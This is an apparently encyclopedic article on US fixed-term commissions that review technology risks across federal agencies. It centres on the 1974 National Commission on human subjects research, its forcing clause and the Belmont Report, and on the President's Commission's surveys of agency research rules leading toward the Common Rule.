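# Fixed-term commissions that review emerging technology risks across US federal agencies

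## What a fixed-term commission is and what it can do

A fixed-term commission is a temporary government body whose appointed members study a subject, report on it and disband on a set date or after a set event. Since the 1970s, US Presidents and Congresses have used such commissions to find out how federal agencies handle a new or risky field of science or technology. The first commissions covered research on human subjects, and later ones covered genetic engineering, cybersecurity, biotechnology and artificial intelligence. In each of these fields, many agencies fund, use or regulate some part of the work under their own statutes, and no single official is in charge of the whole field. Congress has a similar difficulty because its committees also divide up subjects. Between 2023 and 2026, members of Congress and others proposed several versions of a national AI commission, meaning any fixed-term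 federal body to review AI risks or AI oversight, whatever its name.

### How a commission begins

Some fixed-term commissions are called boards, panels or task forces, while some bodies with "commission" in their names are permanent. US law does not define a congressional commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) defines one as an independent body that Congress establishes for a limited time, that has an advisory or commemorative role, that reports to Congress, and that has at least some members appointed by members of Congress. By that definition, Congress created 174 commissions between 1989 and 2025, including some set up to mark anniversaries.

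A President can also create a commission by executive order, a directive to agencies that needs no new legislation and that a later President can revoke. Ronald Reagan set up a commission on housing this way, with up to 22 members whom he appointed from private life and from state and local government. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 federal advisory committees in fiscal year 2023, of which statutes required 58% and presidential directives 3%. A commission created by executive order depends on the White House for its survival, whereas no executive order can close a committee that a statute requires.

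Most statutes divide the appointments among congressional leaders of both parties. Some also let the President or a cabinet secretary fill seats, and some give a seat to whoever holds a particular office. Straus (2022), in *Designing Congressional Commissions*, examined 168 commissions, which ranged from 5 to 33 members. Congress often asks for members who have expertise in the subject or represent affected groups. Involving more officials in the appointments gives more of them a stake in the result, but it also creates more chances for delay. Statutes have allowed from 15 days to 18 months to fill the seats.

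### Which branch it belongs to

When congressional leaders and the executive branch both supply a commission's members, lawyers have to decide which branch the commission belongs to. The Justice Department argued in *Executive Branch Participation in the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2020) that every commission that performs federal functions must belong to a single branch, because a commission that answers to two branches is not fully accountable to either.

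Congress had created the Solarium Commission, which studied defense against cyberattacks, in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019. Congress passes this defense policy law every year and often uses it to enact commission recommendations as well. Four of the commission's fourteen members were senior executive officials, and congressional leaders appointed the other ten. The statute did not specify which branch the commission belonged to. The department's lawyers concluded that it was part of the legislative branch because congressional leaders had appointed most of its members, Congress was the main audience for its report, and anyone who defied its subpoenas faced the penalties for contempt of Congress.

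Because of this label, the department advised the four executive officials not to vote on or sign the final report, and to treat requests for confidential material like requests from a congressional committee. A commission designed to bring agencies and legislators together thus lost the votes of its agency members. The opinion is the executive branch's own reading of the Constitution, and it favors presidential control of officials. Its test for which branch a commission belongs to also requires judgment. In 1982 the department had placed a commission on Native Hawaiians in the executive branch because the President appointed every member, even though Congress had set it up to advise Congress.

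### Staff, money and access to agencies

Most statutes let a commission hire a director and staff outside the ordinary civil service rules, engage consultants, and borrow employees from agencies. Some commissions have had few or no full-time staff, while the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 had about 80. Members usually receive only their travel costs. When Congress pays them, it most often pays a daily share of an annual salary that was $197,200 in 2026.

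Among congressional commissions with reported spending, the Congressional Research Service found totals from several hundred thousand dollars to over $13 million. The money may come from a separate appropriation or an agency's budget, and some commemorative commissions rely on donations. A commission may depend on an agency it reviews for offices, funds and some of its staff. Congress has sometimes guarded against this conflict of interest, and it barred NASA from lending employees to a commission that would investigate spaceflight accidents.

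Access to information matters most when a commission has a survey mandate, a legal instruction to examine the rules and practice of many or all federal agencies on one subject. The President's Commission on bioethics had an early one, as Congress directed it to report every two years on how well federal policies protected human research subjects. Commission statutes commonly entitle members to whatever information they need from any agency but, as Straus points out, seldom provide a way to enforce that right. Only 12 congressional commissions between 1989 and 2021 could issue subpoenas, in part because legislators feared that unelected members would misuse them. Congress has also tried publicity, telling a commission on wartime contracting to notify the relevant committees when it could not get documents or testimony, and requiring a commission on veterans' care to report every 30 days on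 how well agencies were cooperating.

### Why it ends

The law that creates a commission also sets when it closes, usually a number of days after the final report. The Solarium Commission had 120 days to wind up its affairs and testify to Congress. Report deadlines have ranged from under six months to three years or more, and finding members, staff and offices can take six months before any study begins. If Congress fixes a calendar date for the report, each late appointment shortens the study. Members keep their full time if the deadline is counted from the first meeting, but Congress waits longer for the report. Either way, the people who wrote the recommendations usually leave before agencies have had time to carry them out.

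### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Presidential commissions generally fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, as do statutory commissions that advise the executive branch. Congress passed the Act in 1972, after a House committee found that advisory groups were multiplying without a common policy for their use. It governs the openness, balance and duration of most bodies that advise the President and agencies. A committee's membership must be fairly balanced in points of view. Its meetings are open to the public unless officials invoke an exemption, and agencies must announce them at least 15 days ahead. A designated federal official attends every meeting and can adjourn it.

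Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Congress reissued without change of meaning in Public Law 117-286 (2022), a committee ends two years after its creation unless a statute sets another term or the President or officer who created it renews it. Each renewal lasts two years. A President who has lost interest in a commission can let its term expire or revoke the order sooner.

The second provision requires the President or a delegate to send Congress a report stating "either proposals for action or reasons for inaction" on the public recommendations of any committee that advises the President. The report is due within one year after the committee submits its own. This duty is modest, since a President can meet it by explaining why nothing will happen, and the Act sets no penalty for missing the deadline. It also does not apply when a committee advises only an agency head.

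Neither provision applies to legislative-branch commissions. The Act defines an advisory committee as one that advises the President, an agency or an officer of the federal government, so a body that exists to advise Congress falls outside it. Congress often removes doubt by exempting a commission in its own statute, as it did for the Solarium Commission. Congress then has to create any duty to respond to the commission's report. For Solarium, it required the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to send their assessments of the report to congressional committees within 60 days.

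The same 2018 law also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with opposite rules on public access. It placed this commission in the executive branch and did not exempt it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The commission did not open its meetings, and a privacy group sued. In *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), the federal district court in Washington ruled that one body could be subject both to this Act and to the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request agency records. As Lawfare reported, the commission therefore had to hold open meetings and release its records without waiting for requests.

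### Regulators, agency committees and interagency councils

Some permanent regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, are also called commissions. Unlike them, a fixed-term commission has a closing date and cannot issue licenses or binding rules.

An agency's own advisory committee more closely resembles a fixed-term commission. It also brings in outsiders, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to it. But the agency head creates it, defines its task and receives its advice, and the agency pays for its support. The Department of Health and Human Services alone reported 264 advisory committees in fiscal year 2023. Such a committee can advise its agency well without having the authority to examine how other departments handle the same technology.

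An interagency council consists of officials from several agencies who coordinate policy across departments. It need not meet in public, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 excludes committees made up wholly of federal employees. Its members know the programs from inside and can change them, but unlike outside commissioners, they are reviewing their own work.

Two councils of this kind, both attached to the White House science office, appear repeatedly in the history of technology reviews. Congress created the Federal Coordinating Council for Science, Engineering, and Technology in 1976. The statute (U.S. Code, 2011) gave seats to the director of the science office and one policy-level official from each of 13 departments and agencies. An order under a 1977 reorganization plan abolished the statutory council, but a body with the same name continued through the presidency of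 George H. W. Bush. *Government Briefs*, a column in The Scientist from William Graham's time as Reagan's science adviser, described the council's approach to problems such as biotechnology as so timid that few people knew it existed.

President Clinton established its successor, the National Science and Technology Council, by executive order on November 23, 1993. The President chairs it, and its members include the Vice President, cabinet secretaries and the heads of agencies with large science programs. This gives it far more formal authority than the older council had, though committees and subcommittees of less senior officials do much of its work.

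### Advice and what can give it force

A fixed-term commission that studies policy can only advise. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, the President or a federal officer makes every decision on the matters a covered commission studies, unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. Congress usually has no duty even to respond to a commission it created. A recommendation takes effect when an agency changes its rules or practice, the President orders a change, or Congress passes a law.

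Congress can make a commission's advice harder to ignore. One way is a forcing clause, which legally requires an agency to adopt a commission's recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. The National Commission on human subjects research, created in 1974, worked under an early forcing clause. Congress went further with military bases. It had a commission draw up a list of bases to close in each of five rounds between 1988 and 2005. Once the President approved a list, it took effect unless Congress enacted a resolution rejecting all of it. The procedure suited base closures because most legislators agreed that some bases should close, but each wanted to save the one at home. It would be harder to apply to recommendations on a new technology, which rarely come as a finished list and often need an agency to draft detailed rules.

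The Congressional Research Service reports that, according to critics, Congress uses commissions to avoid blame. Members take credit for addressing a controversy and leave the difficult choices to appointees. If the critics are right, a commission may serve its sponsors' purpose even when nobody acts on its report.

### What counts as success

Bradford Gray, a professor at Yale, wrote *Bioethics Commissions* (1995) for an Institute of Medicine committee that was considering whether the country needed another bioethics commission. He argued that whether a commission has succeeded depends on the criteria and on how long one waits to judge it. A report that breaks a political deadlock is a success to the side it favors and a disaster to the other. A philosopher may judge the same report by the rigor of its reasoning and find it wanting. Gray's example was *Defining Death*, a 1981 report that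 widely influenced state laws but left some philosophers unsatisfied.

New regulation is the easiest result to trace to a commission, especially where a forcing clause requires an agency to respond publicly. Even then, the agency may already have been planning the rule. New law is just as visible, but it needs a majority in Congress, which no commission controls, so a good report can fail to produce legislation for reasons unrelated to its quality. Statistical studies of commissions have to rely on countable outcomes like these, so they can undercount influence on debate. Gray recalled a commission on the cost of medical care that published its final report in 1932. It failed legislatively, but people in health policy were still discussing it more than sixty years later.

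Whether agencies adopt a commission's recommendations and how quickly they do so are separate measures, and the verdict on a commission can depend on when it is judged. In 1981 the President's Commission on bioethics published a report on protecting human subjects. Many federal agencies adopted a shared regulation on the subject, the Common Rule, in 1991, so an observer in 1985 would have seen a recommendation that had not yet produced a common regulation.

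## The National Commission on human subjects research, 1974 to 1978

The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research was the first federal bioethics commission. Congress created it in 1974, after the public learned of the Tuskegee syphilis study. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), the U.S. Public Health Service and several foundations had begun the study some forty years earlier. It followed about 600 African American men around Tuskegee, Alabama, more than 400 of whom had syphilis. Researchers recruited them with promises of free treatment, food and burials. They withheld penicillin long after 1945, when it was clearly the preferred drug, and the Public Health Service told draft boards not to induct the men, to keep the Army from treating them. The study ended in 1972, when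 it became front-page news.

The Public Health Service belonged to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), now the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Charles McCarthy worked in the legislative office of HEW's National Institutes of Health (NIH), where his superior told him to write the government's defense of the Tuskegee syphilis study. In HHS's *Oral History of the Belmont Report*, he recalled writing half a page saying that there was no defense and that the government could only promise to prevent a repetition. HEW Secretary Elliot Richardson made that promise at a Senate hearing and told the staff to carry it out. HEW also appointed an outside panel, the Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel. Its *Report on Charge III* lists among the panel's tasks judging whether the department's existing protections for research patients were "adequate and effective."

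The idea of a commission predated the scandal. Senator Walter Mondale had held hearings in the late 1960s on how government should deal with new medical technologies, but the House did not respond. *What's the Use?* (Brian and Cook-Deegan, 2017) reports that the heart surgeon Christiaan Barnard and the biochemist Arthur Kornberg warned Congress that moralizers would use a commission to obstruct research. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, thought decisions about new medical technologies needed public deliberation.

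After Tuskegee, Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a separate agency, modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission, to regulate every federal agency that funded or conducted research on people. NIH did not want another agency regulating it, and Representative Paul Rogers introduced a bill for an advisory commission instead. By McCarthy's account, Kennedy agreed to support the Rogers bill if HEW issued regulations. The department skipped its usual clearances, which took about two years, and published the rules on May 30, 1974. The *National Research Act* (1974) became law on July 12. The compromise produced immediate rules at one department instead of a regulator with authority over many agencies.

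### Members and mandate

The Act told the HEW Secretary to appoint eleven members within 60 days. Exactly five had to have done research on human subjects. Members served for the life of the commission and elected their own chair, Kenneth Ryan, who headed obstetrics and gynecology at Harvard Medical School. The others included David Louisell, a law professor who strongly opposed abortion. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects (1979) also listed Patricia King, a Georgetown lawyer, and Karen Lebacqz, a professor of Christian ethics. McCarthy recalled that few members had a national reputation and that people at the time thought the commission weak.

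Congress asked the commission to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on people and to write guidelines based on them. It also asked for studies of consent by children, prisoners and "the institutionalized mentally infirm," of psychosurgery (brain surgery meant to change behavior or emotions), and of institutional review boards, the committees at universities and hospitals that review proposed studies on people. McCarthy was an official at NIH, whose research the commission would examine. He said from memory thirty years later that he drafted the list of duties himself in one afternoon, after Rogers's staff asked for it by the close of business. He thought the topics had nothing in common, so in the last minutes he added the study of principles.

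The commission's mandate centered on research that HEW conducted or supported and did not call for a full survey of federal research. The head of any federal department had to supply information at the chair's request. For research outside HEW's control, the commission was to decide whether human subjects needed some new form of protection and, if so, propose it to Congress.

### How the forcing clause worked

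Section 205 of the National Research Act contained the forcing clause. It covered any recommendation that the commission made under its main list of duties, and it set out these steps:

1. Within 60 days of receiving a recommendation, the Secretary had to publish it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, and let interested people submit written comments.
2. The Secretary had to consider the recommendation together with the comments.
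3. Within 180 days of publication, the Secretary had to decide whether the proposed action was appropriate to protect human subjects in research that HEW conducted or supported.
4. A Secretary who decided against the action had to publish that decision with "an adequate statement of the reasons." A Secretary who decided in favor had to act "as expeditiously as is feasible."

The Secretary therefore had at most 240 days to accept a recommendation or publicly reject it. This was stricter than the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which gave the President one year to respond. McCarthy believed the clause worked because no Secretary wanted to publicly disagree with an ethics commission. Earlier Secretaries had been able to ignore such advice without explanation.

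The clause set a deadline for the decision but none for finishing a regulation, so a Secretary could accept a recommendation and then take years to write the rule. It set no penalty for missing a deadline. It bound only the HEW Secretary, which left other departments free to ignore the commission. It also did not apply to a "special study" of advances in biomedical research, which Congress had assigned to the commission in a different section of the Act.

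### Fetal research: from report to regulation

Fetal research was the commission's first and most urgent topic. During the debate on the Act, a New York congressman had sent colleagues photographs of an experiment on the heads of aborted fetuses and blamed NIH. According to McCarthy, NIH staff traced the work to a researcher in Finland whom NIH did not fund. Congress still barred HEW from conducting or supporting research on a living fetus, before or after an induced abortion, unless the purpose was to help that fetus survive. The ban would last until the commission made its recommendations, which were due four months after its members took office.

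The commissioners met each month on a Friday and Saturday. Their third meeting, for example, was on February 14 and 15, 1975 (National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, *Transcript of the third meeting*, 1975). They held hearings and commissioned papers, and McCarthy recalled that they found no serious abuse of pregnant women or fetuses in research. They were deeply divided over abortion. Gray, who had served on the commission's staff, described long and passionate meetings in which members still took one another's views seriously. He thought it helped that the staff held a dinner or other social occasion on the Friday night of each meeting.

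The commission issued its report in May 1975, and HEW had turned the recommendations into regulations by July, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. McCarthy, who helped draft the rules, remembered the date as August. By either account, HEW took about three months or less, while the clause allowed 240 days just to reach a decision.

The Office of Technology Assessment attributed this speed to the forcing clause, but its own history of the rules points to other causes as well. HEW had proposed rules on fetal research in 1973 and revised them in 1974, and both Congress and the public had attacked them. The commission recommended similar rules, but this time they won praise from all sides. HEW already had a draft and needed political cover, which the commission supplied. The ban also gave NIH and its scientists a reason to want the matter settled quickly. The clause may have hurried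 the Secretary, but this case cannot show how it would have worked on a recommendation that HEW disliked.

The settlement lasted about a decade. In the mid-1980s scientists began to graft fetal tissue into patients' brains, a use the 1975 rules did not specifically address. In 1988 the government imposed a new moratorium on funding transplants of tissue from induced abortions.

### The dispute over independence

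The commission was part of HEW, and NIH housed it. The Act provided no money, so in the commission's first year NIH's institutes paid its costs from their discretionary funds and lent it employees, while McCarthy found it empty offices and discarded government furniture. Although the Act let the commission appoint its own staff, NIH did the hiring. It appointed one of its career officials, Charles Lowe, as executive director. Michael Yesley, a government lawyer who became staff director, told HHS that NIH selected him on the recommendation of HEW's general counsel and that the commission hired no one.

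Lowe took an active part in running the staff, which included two people from his own NIH office. According to Gray, commissioners came to see a conflict between his position at NIH and their duty to judge the ethics of research that NIH paid for. Tension grew over the first few months until the commission asked Lowe to resign. Yesley then ran the staff and concentrated on doing what the commissioners wanted. The staff read the transcript of each meeting closely and turned the discussion into draft text, which they mailed ten days before the next meeting.

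The commission stayed inside NIH after Lowe left, and the department continued to fund it, spending about $5 million over its life. Gray found that budget limits could have threatened the commission's independence but never did. Yesley called the budget fairly liberal and estimated that half of it went to outside research, which he considered essential. He said commissions with only three or four staff members produce their members' opinions rather than the results of an investigation. McCarthy, the department's official liaison to the commission, told HEW's research agencies what the commissioners were discussing and invited the agencies to testify. McCarthy said Lowe later helped him draft the fetal research rules. The commission had won control of its staff, but NIH officials still wrote the regulations that followed from its work.

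### What became of the other reports

The commission published ten reports. In 1993 Gray sent questionnaires to its surviving members and seven former staff members, and six from each group replied. They were judging their own work, but their ratings vary enough to be informative.

| Report | Year | What HEW did | Respondents who called it very successful (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on the Fetus | 1975 | Issued regulations | 7 |
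| Research Involving Prisoners | 1976 | Issued regulations | 5 |
| Research Involving Children | 1977 | Issued regulations | 9 |
| Psychosurgery | 1977 | Largely ignored it | 1 |
| Research Involving Those Institutionalized as Mentally Infirm | 1978 | Proposed regulations but never finished them | 2 |
| Institutional Review Boards | 1978 | Issued regulations | 9 |
| The Belmont Report | 1978 | Recommended it to research institutions | 10 |

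The report on children was the Commission's clearest success apart from the Belmont Report. It distinguished a parent's consent from a child's own agreement, which it called assent. Respondents praised its logic and said researchers had accepted it.

The report on prisoners also led to regulations, but former members and staff disagreed about whether the result was good. Drug companies had used prisoners to test the safety of new drugs. Yesley called the issue a close one, because the tests took advantage of people in confinement but seemed to carry little risk. Several respondents said the report had ended research on prisoners, and some regretted it. Critics called its reasoning illogical or too paternalistic. HEW's regulations also did not cover most of the research, since drug companies or other federal agencies paid for it.

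Congress had included psychosurgery in the commission's mandate amid public alarm about operations on mental patients, but the surgery was largely a matter of medical practice, and the commission had been chosen for its knowledge of research. Some respondents thought that doctors did not regard the commission's views as authoritative. Others believed that its report had discouraged the surgery, even though HEW did little in response to the report.

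The report on people in mental institutions shows the limits of the forcing clause most plainly. HEW proposed regulations after the commission closed but never finalized them, which the Office of Technology Assessment called a violation of the law. Researchers and patients' advocates were by then moving away from large institutions, and Gray's respondents thought the focus on institutionalized patients made the report look dated. Agencies other than NIH, particularly the National Institute of Mental Health, provided most of the money for research on these patients.

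The Office of Technology Assessment reported more generally that HEW began to ignore the clause for later reports once the commission had disbanded. Its source was Robert Levine, a Yale physician whom the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects (1978) listed as a special consultant, so the charge comes from someone close to the commission. However, HEW did not abandon the procedure at once. It published one of the later reports, dated September 1, 1978, in the Federal Register on November 30, about 90 days after that date, though the clause allowed 60 days from receipt. It went on to adopt rules on review boards. When the procedure stalled, no commissioners remained in office to complain.

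Three other reports had almost no effect. Congress added one of them, on the public disclosure of research proposals, after the commission was already at work (House of Representatives, *Health Research and Health Services Amendments of 1976*, 1976). Another applied the commission's principles to HEW's health services. The third was the special study, which the commission largely handed to a contractor. Only about ten of its 568 pages were the commission's own report. Gray found that none of the members had particular expertise or interest in these subjects. Ryan seems to have recognized the danger of taking on more subjects. When someone asked the commission to look into the new biotechnology, he refused, saying it had to finish its first job.

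### The Belmont Report

The Belmont Report came from the duty McCarthy said he had added at the last minute. It named three principles for research on people. Respect for persons requires researchers to obtain informed consent and to protect those who cannot fully decide for themselves. Beneficence requires them to weigh the risks of a study against its benefits. Justice requires them to choose subjects fairly. The report gives reviewers considerations to weigh but does not settle hard cases.

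The commissioners found it easier to agree on recommendations than on reasons. Yesley recalled many meetings with philosophers who tried to justify conclusions the commissioners had already reached. He regarded the Belmont Report as an "add-on" of academic interest and expected the reports on particular groups to matter more.

The commission proposed no detailed rule in the Belmont Report and instead asked HEW to adopt the whole document as policy (*Protection Commission Asks HEW To Adopt Entire Report As Policy*, The Cancer Letter, 1979). A later administrative decision contributed much to the report's wide use. McCarthy had moved to the NIH office that oversaw protections for research subjects. Institutions receiving research money already had to promise in writing to follow the regulations, and his office also required them to name a set of ethical principles. The office recommended Belmont,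 and McCarthy could think of only two or three institutions that had chosen anything else. Some of Gray's respondents worried that people had come to repeat the three principles without thinking.

The Belmont Report became the commission's most influential report without a fight over the forcing clause, because an office that remained after 1978 made it a routine part of receiving federal money. HEW's unfinished rules on mental patients had no comparable sponsor.

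### The Office of Technology Assessment's review

By 1992 the federal government had been without a working bioethics commission for most of a decade. Three senators, including Kennedy, asked the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, what Congress could learn from earlier bodies if it wanted to create another. The staff studied the statutes and charters of four federal bodies, including the National Commission, and interviewed or collected written material from scores of people. In December 1992 they held a one-day workshop with people who had served on such bodies or used their work, including McCarthy, Yesley and two former commissioners, King and Donald Seldin. This gave the review good inside knowledge, but it also meant that some participants were assessing their own work.

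The review identified six factors that mattered to a commission's success and put budget first. The others were its mandate, how its members were appointed, its place in the government, its intended audience, and the rules for reporting and response. A new fixed-term commission with 15 members and a staff of 12, producing six reports in four years, would cost an estimated $1.92 million a year. The review found such a commission suitable for broad questions about medicine and health care. For judging individual research projects, it preferred a permanent board because a troubling proposal can arrive at any time.

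The review also judged that the National Commission benefited from its place within the department it advised, despite the quarrel over Lowe. Members served throughout, which built trust, though one told the reviewers that their ideas had become less fresh by the end. The review therefore favored rotating members but warned that short terms would make consensus harder.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that whether and how an agency must respond to a commission is probably more important than how the commission reports. It compared the National Commission, which had a forcing clause, with the Ethics Advisory Board, which HEW set up on the commission's recommendation and whose advice carried no such clause. HEW largely ignored the board's advice, even when the board was unanimous. The comparison is weak evidence because the two bodies had different subjects and political circumstances,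 and the office did not claim that the clause was sufficient. In 1993, some fifteen years after the commission reported on research in mental institutions, HHS still had no final rule on the subject.

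## The President's Commission and the Common Rule, 1980 to 1991

On November 9, 1978, as the National Commission was finishing its work, Public Law 95-622 created a successor, the President's Commission, to study ethical problems in medicine and in biomedical and behavioral research. The new commission's survey mandate and forcing clause covered every federal agency, whereas the earlier clause had bound only HEW. One of its recommendations led to the Common Rule almost ten years later.

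### The 1978 statute

Congress placed the commission's charter in the Public Health Service Act. The President appointed all eleven members, and the Senate had to confirm the chair. Three members had to be distinguished in biomedical or behavioral research and three in medicine or health care. The other five came from a list of fields that included ethics, theology, law and the social sciences. Full-time federal employees could not serve. Members served staggered terms of two, three or four years, whereas members of the National Commission had served until it ended.

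Federal officials took part as liaison officers instead of members. Congress required six agency heads to name one each: the Secretaries of HEW and Defense, the Director of Central Intelligence, the Administrator of Veterans' Affairs, and the directors of the White House science office and the National Science Foundation. Every agency head had to supply information the chair requested. The commission could obtain security clearances for its members and staff to see classified material, but it could not issue subpoenas.

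Congress assigned the commission five subjects: informed consent, the definition of death, genetic testing and counseling, unequal access to health services, and privacy. The President could add more, and the commission could take up related subjects on its own initiative. Every two years, the commission also had to report on the "adequacy and uniformity" of all agencies' rules for protecting human subjects and of the way agencies implemented them.

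The clause requiring agencies to respond kept the 1974 deadlines. An agency had 60 days to publish a recommendation for comment and 180 more to accept it or publish its reasons for refusing. The clause now covered any agency that received a recommendation about its rules or policies, and it also required each agency to notify the commission of its decision. By December 15 each year, the commission had to send the President and Congress a complete list of its recommendations to agencies and the actions agencies had taken. This let Congress see which agencies had failed to respond, although the statute again set no penalty.

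Congress authorized $5 million for each of four fiscal years, 1979 to 1982. Gray put the commission's total spending at less than $4 million. The Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to the commission, except that Congress fixed its closing date at December 31, 1982, so a slow start reduced the time it had to work. President Carter did not formally establish the commission until December 17, 1979, thirteen months after the law passed, and the members first met in January 1980. Even with a three-month extension, they had just over three years, and the second "two-year" survey had little more than one year.

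### How the commission surveyed the agencies

The National Commission had surveyed federal agencies in 1975, and the President's Commission used a similar method on a larger scale. Its staff wrote to 83 agencies, leaving out only those they were confident did no research on people, such as the Department of Labor. In March 1980 they sent twenty agencies the National Commission's summary of their rules and asked them to update it. They asked the others whether they now conducted or paid for such research. HHS later reprinted the resulting report in the Federal Register as *Protection of Human Subjects* (1982).

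Each agency received the same definitions of scientific research and of a human subject. Those that did research on people had to send copies of their rules, compare the rules with HEW's, explain how they monitored projects, and describe any injuries or departures from approved plans. In June 1981 the staff sent draft summaries to the agency heads for correction and asked for documents to support any significant change.

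The reply to the survey from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) showed why common definitions mattered. Donna Shalala, then an assistant secretary there, said that HUD had never sponsored research on human subjects, apart from one joint study of an additive meant to stop children from eating paint chips. She disputed the National Commission's view that an experiment with housing allowances was such research. The President's Commission pursued the question at a hearing in July 1980 and in letters afterward. HUD then acknowledged that some of its research might put people at risk, and in February 1981 it began to require independent review of those projects. The survey thus changed an agency's practice before the commission made any recommendation. The commissioners still found HUD's policy incomplete because it gave reviewers no standards to apply.

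The President's Commission treated HHS's regulations as adequate because the National Commission had reviewed them thoroughly, and it judged other agencies' rules by how closely they matched HHS's. This made the comparison manageable but gave the commission little chance to find a weakness that all agencies had copied from HHS.

### What the 1981 report found

Seventeen departments and agencies conducted or supported the kind of research that HHS regulated. Three of them had components with separate rules, so the commission examined 23 bodies in all. It also chose to review the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials that companies pay for.

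Of the 22 bodies other than HHS, 17 had rules that substantially matched HHS's. Two of the 17 applied them to only part of their research. The Department of Education covered contracts but not grants, and NASA covered its own studies but not those it paid others to do. HUD and three parts of the Department of Transportation had no formal regulations. Transportation officials said they were drafting some, as they had told the National Commission in 1977.

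The remaining differences were small, but a university review board might handle hundreds of proposals a year for several agencies. The Navy wanted every board member to sign an approval and required boards to keep their records permanently. The highway safety agency required review of research on cadavers, while HHS's rules covered only living people. The Bureau of Prisons allowed only soft drinks and snacks as rewards for taking part. Together, the agencies had more than 200 pages of rules and policies that largely repeated HHS's.

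The commission's findings on implementation, the second half of its mandate, were more troubling. It lacked the time and money to repeat the National Commission's $2 million study of review boards, so it asked what agencies knew about the boards. Most had little first-hand knowledge. HHS relied on written promises from institutions to follow its regulations. In 1981 it sent them a 22-page sample that recited the regulations almost in full, and the commission thought one sentence would have served as well.

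Charles McCarthy, who had helped write the fetal research rules, directed NIH's Office for Protection from Research Risks, which handled these promises. In May 1980 he told the commission that his office had made two site visits in one fiscal year and three in the next. In November 1981 his deputy testified that it had made 80 visits since 1975, many of them to give advice. Officials there agreed that the number of real audits was probably "very small." The FDA, by contrast, inspected about 400 review boards a year.

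The commission could not find out how many people took part in federal research. HHS could count only the participants in some of its in-house programs, about 38,600 people. Agencies also lacked good information on injuries. From 1975 to 1980, review boards and researchers reported only two harmful effects of HHS-supported studies to McCarthy's office, while an FDA official estimated that reports under the FDA's broader requirement numbered in the hundreds.

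### The dispute over misconduct

The commissioners also examined several reported cases of research misconduct. In one, Boston University forced out a cancer research team accused of falsifying data. The team's leader moved to another medical college and received a major new grant from the National Cancer Institute in 1980. That September the commission's chair, Morris Abram, asked the HHS Secretary how the department handled such allegations and whether it disclosed them to reviewers of the scientist's next grant application.

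The new Secretary, Richard Schweiker, replied in April 1981 that most of the answers would depend on the particular case. He declined a meeting and referred the commission to McCarthy, who was both HHS's liaison to the commission and the head of one of the offices it was examining. McCarthy agreed to testify and then withdrew, citing open investigations. Schweiker finally met Abram on December 3, 1981, and offered to have a senior official work out standards with the commission's staff.

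Abram had waited almost fifteen months for that meeting. The commission had used its right to information to obtain agencies' written rules without much difficulty, but it could not use that right to make a department explain a policy it had not settled.

### The recommendations and the second report

The commission published its first survey in December 1981 with nine recommendations. Most importantly, it asked the President to require every agency to adopt HHS's regulations as a common core, while allowing additions consistent with them. It also recommended an HHS office to coordinate and monitor the rules across the government, annual counts of research subjects and injuries, and common procedures for barring researchers guilty of serious misconduct from federal funding.

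The President's Commission also recommended that HHS act promptly on the National Commission's proposals about research on children and people in mental institutions. The National Commission had closed without a final answer on either, so it could no longer press for one. HHS did regulate research on children, but it never finished the rules for people in mental institutions.

The second survey report, *Implementing Human Research Regulations* (March 1983), dealt mainly with how agencies could know whether institutions were following the rules. To study this, the commission had planned visits to 10 to 12 institutions in late 1981 and early 1982. On each visit, three experienced review board members or administrators and one commission staff member would read records, attend board meetings and talk to researchers.

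The commission chose the institutions for their variety, so the visits could test a method of inspection but could not measure how well review boards worked nationally. When Gray surveyed former members and staff ten years later, some credited the commission with showing that such visits were useful. However, the commission issued the report with little publicity. It sent its final report, *Summing Up* (1983), to the White House on March 31 and closed before the 60-day period for publishing the second survey's recommendations ended.

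### Changing members and a wider audience

By then most of the commissioners were new. Two of the original eleven left in the first year because federal employees could not serve, and another left the next year. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan replaced eight of the eleven commissioners as their terms expired. In all, 21 people served, and only three, including Abram, stayed throughout.

Reagan's appointees arrived when the last group of reports was nearly complete. According to Gray, their political qualifications were stronger than their professional ones, and they disagreed with their predecessors on some subjects, especially access to health care. Some former members and staff thought the new appointees had weakened the report on that subject, *Securing Access to Health Care*. Respondents blamed White House politics for harming a report fourteen times, and eight of those times they meant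 this one. This conflict mostly did not affect the surveys of agency rules, perhaps because the parties did not disagree about making paperwork uniform.

Gray concluded that it was wiser to appoint a commission for a fixed period and then start again with new members and a new mandate. He also thought the President's Commission benefited from being an independent agency. The Office of Technology Assessment had leaned toward the opposite view on both points.

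The turnover strengthened the staff's position. Abram owed his appointment largely to his part in Carter's election campaign. He had received experimental treatment but was a layman in most of the commission's subjects, so he hired a leading expert, Alexander Capron, as staff director. Capron recruited specialists in law, philosophy, sociology and medicine, and was the main author of several reports.

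The President's Commission addressed a wider public than the National Commission, which had typically recommended what a particular agency should do. According to Gray, all but three of the President's Commission's reports appealed broadly to policymakers, professionals and the public. The exceptions were *Defining Death*, *Protecting Human Subjects* (the 1981 survey) and *Compensating for Research Injuries*, though *Defining Death* was aimed largely at state laws. The commission also studied genetic engineering in humans at the White House's request, in *Splicing Life*.

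The forcing clause applied only when the commission recommended a change in an agency's own rules or policies. A report on how doctors should talk to patients, for example, triggered no deadline. The commission wrote mostly for audiences other than federal agencies, so it made little use of the clause Congress had given it.

### From the recommendation to the Common Rule

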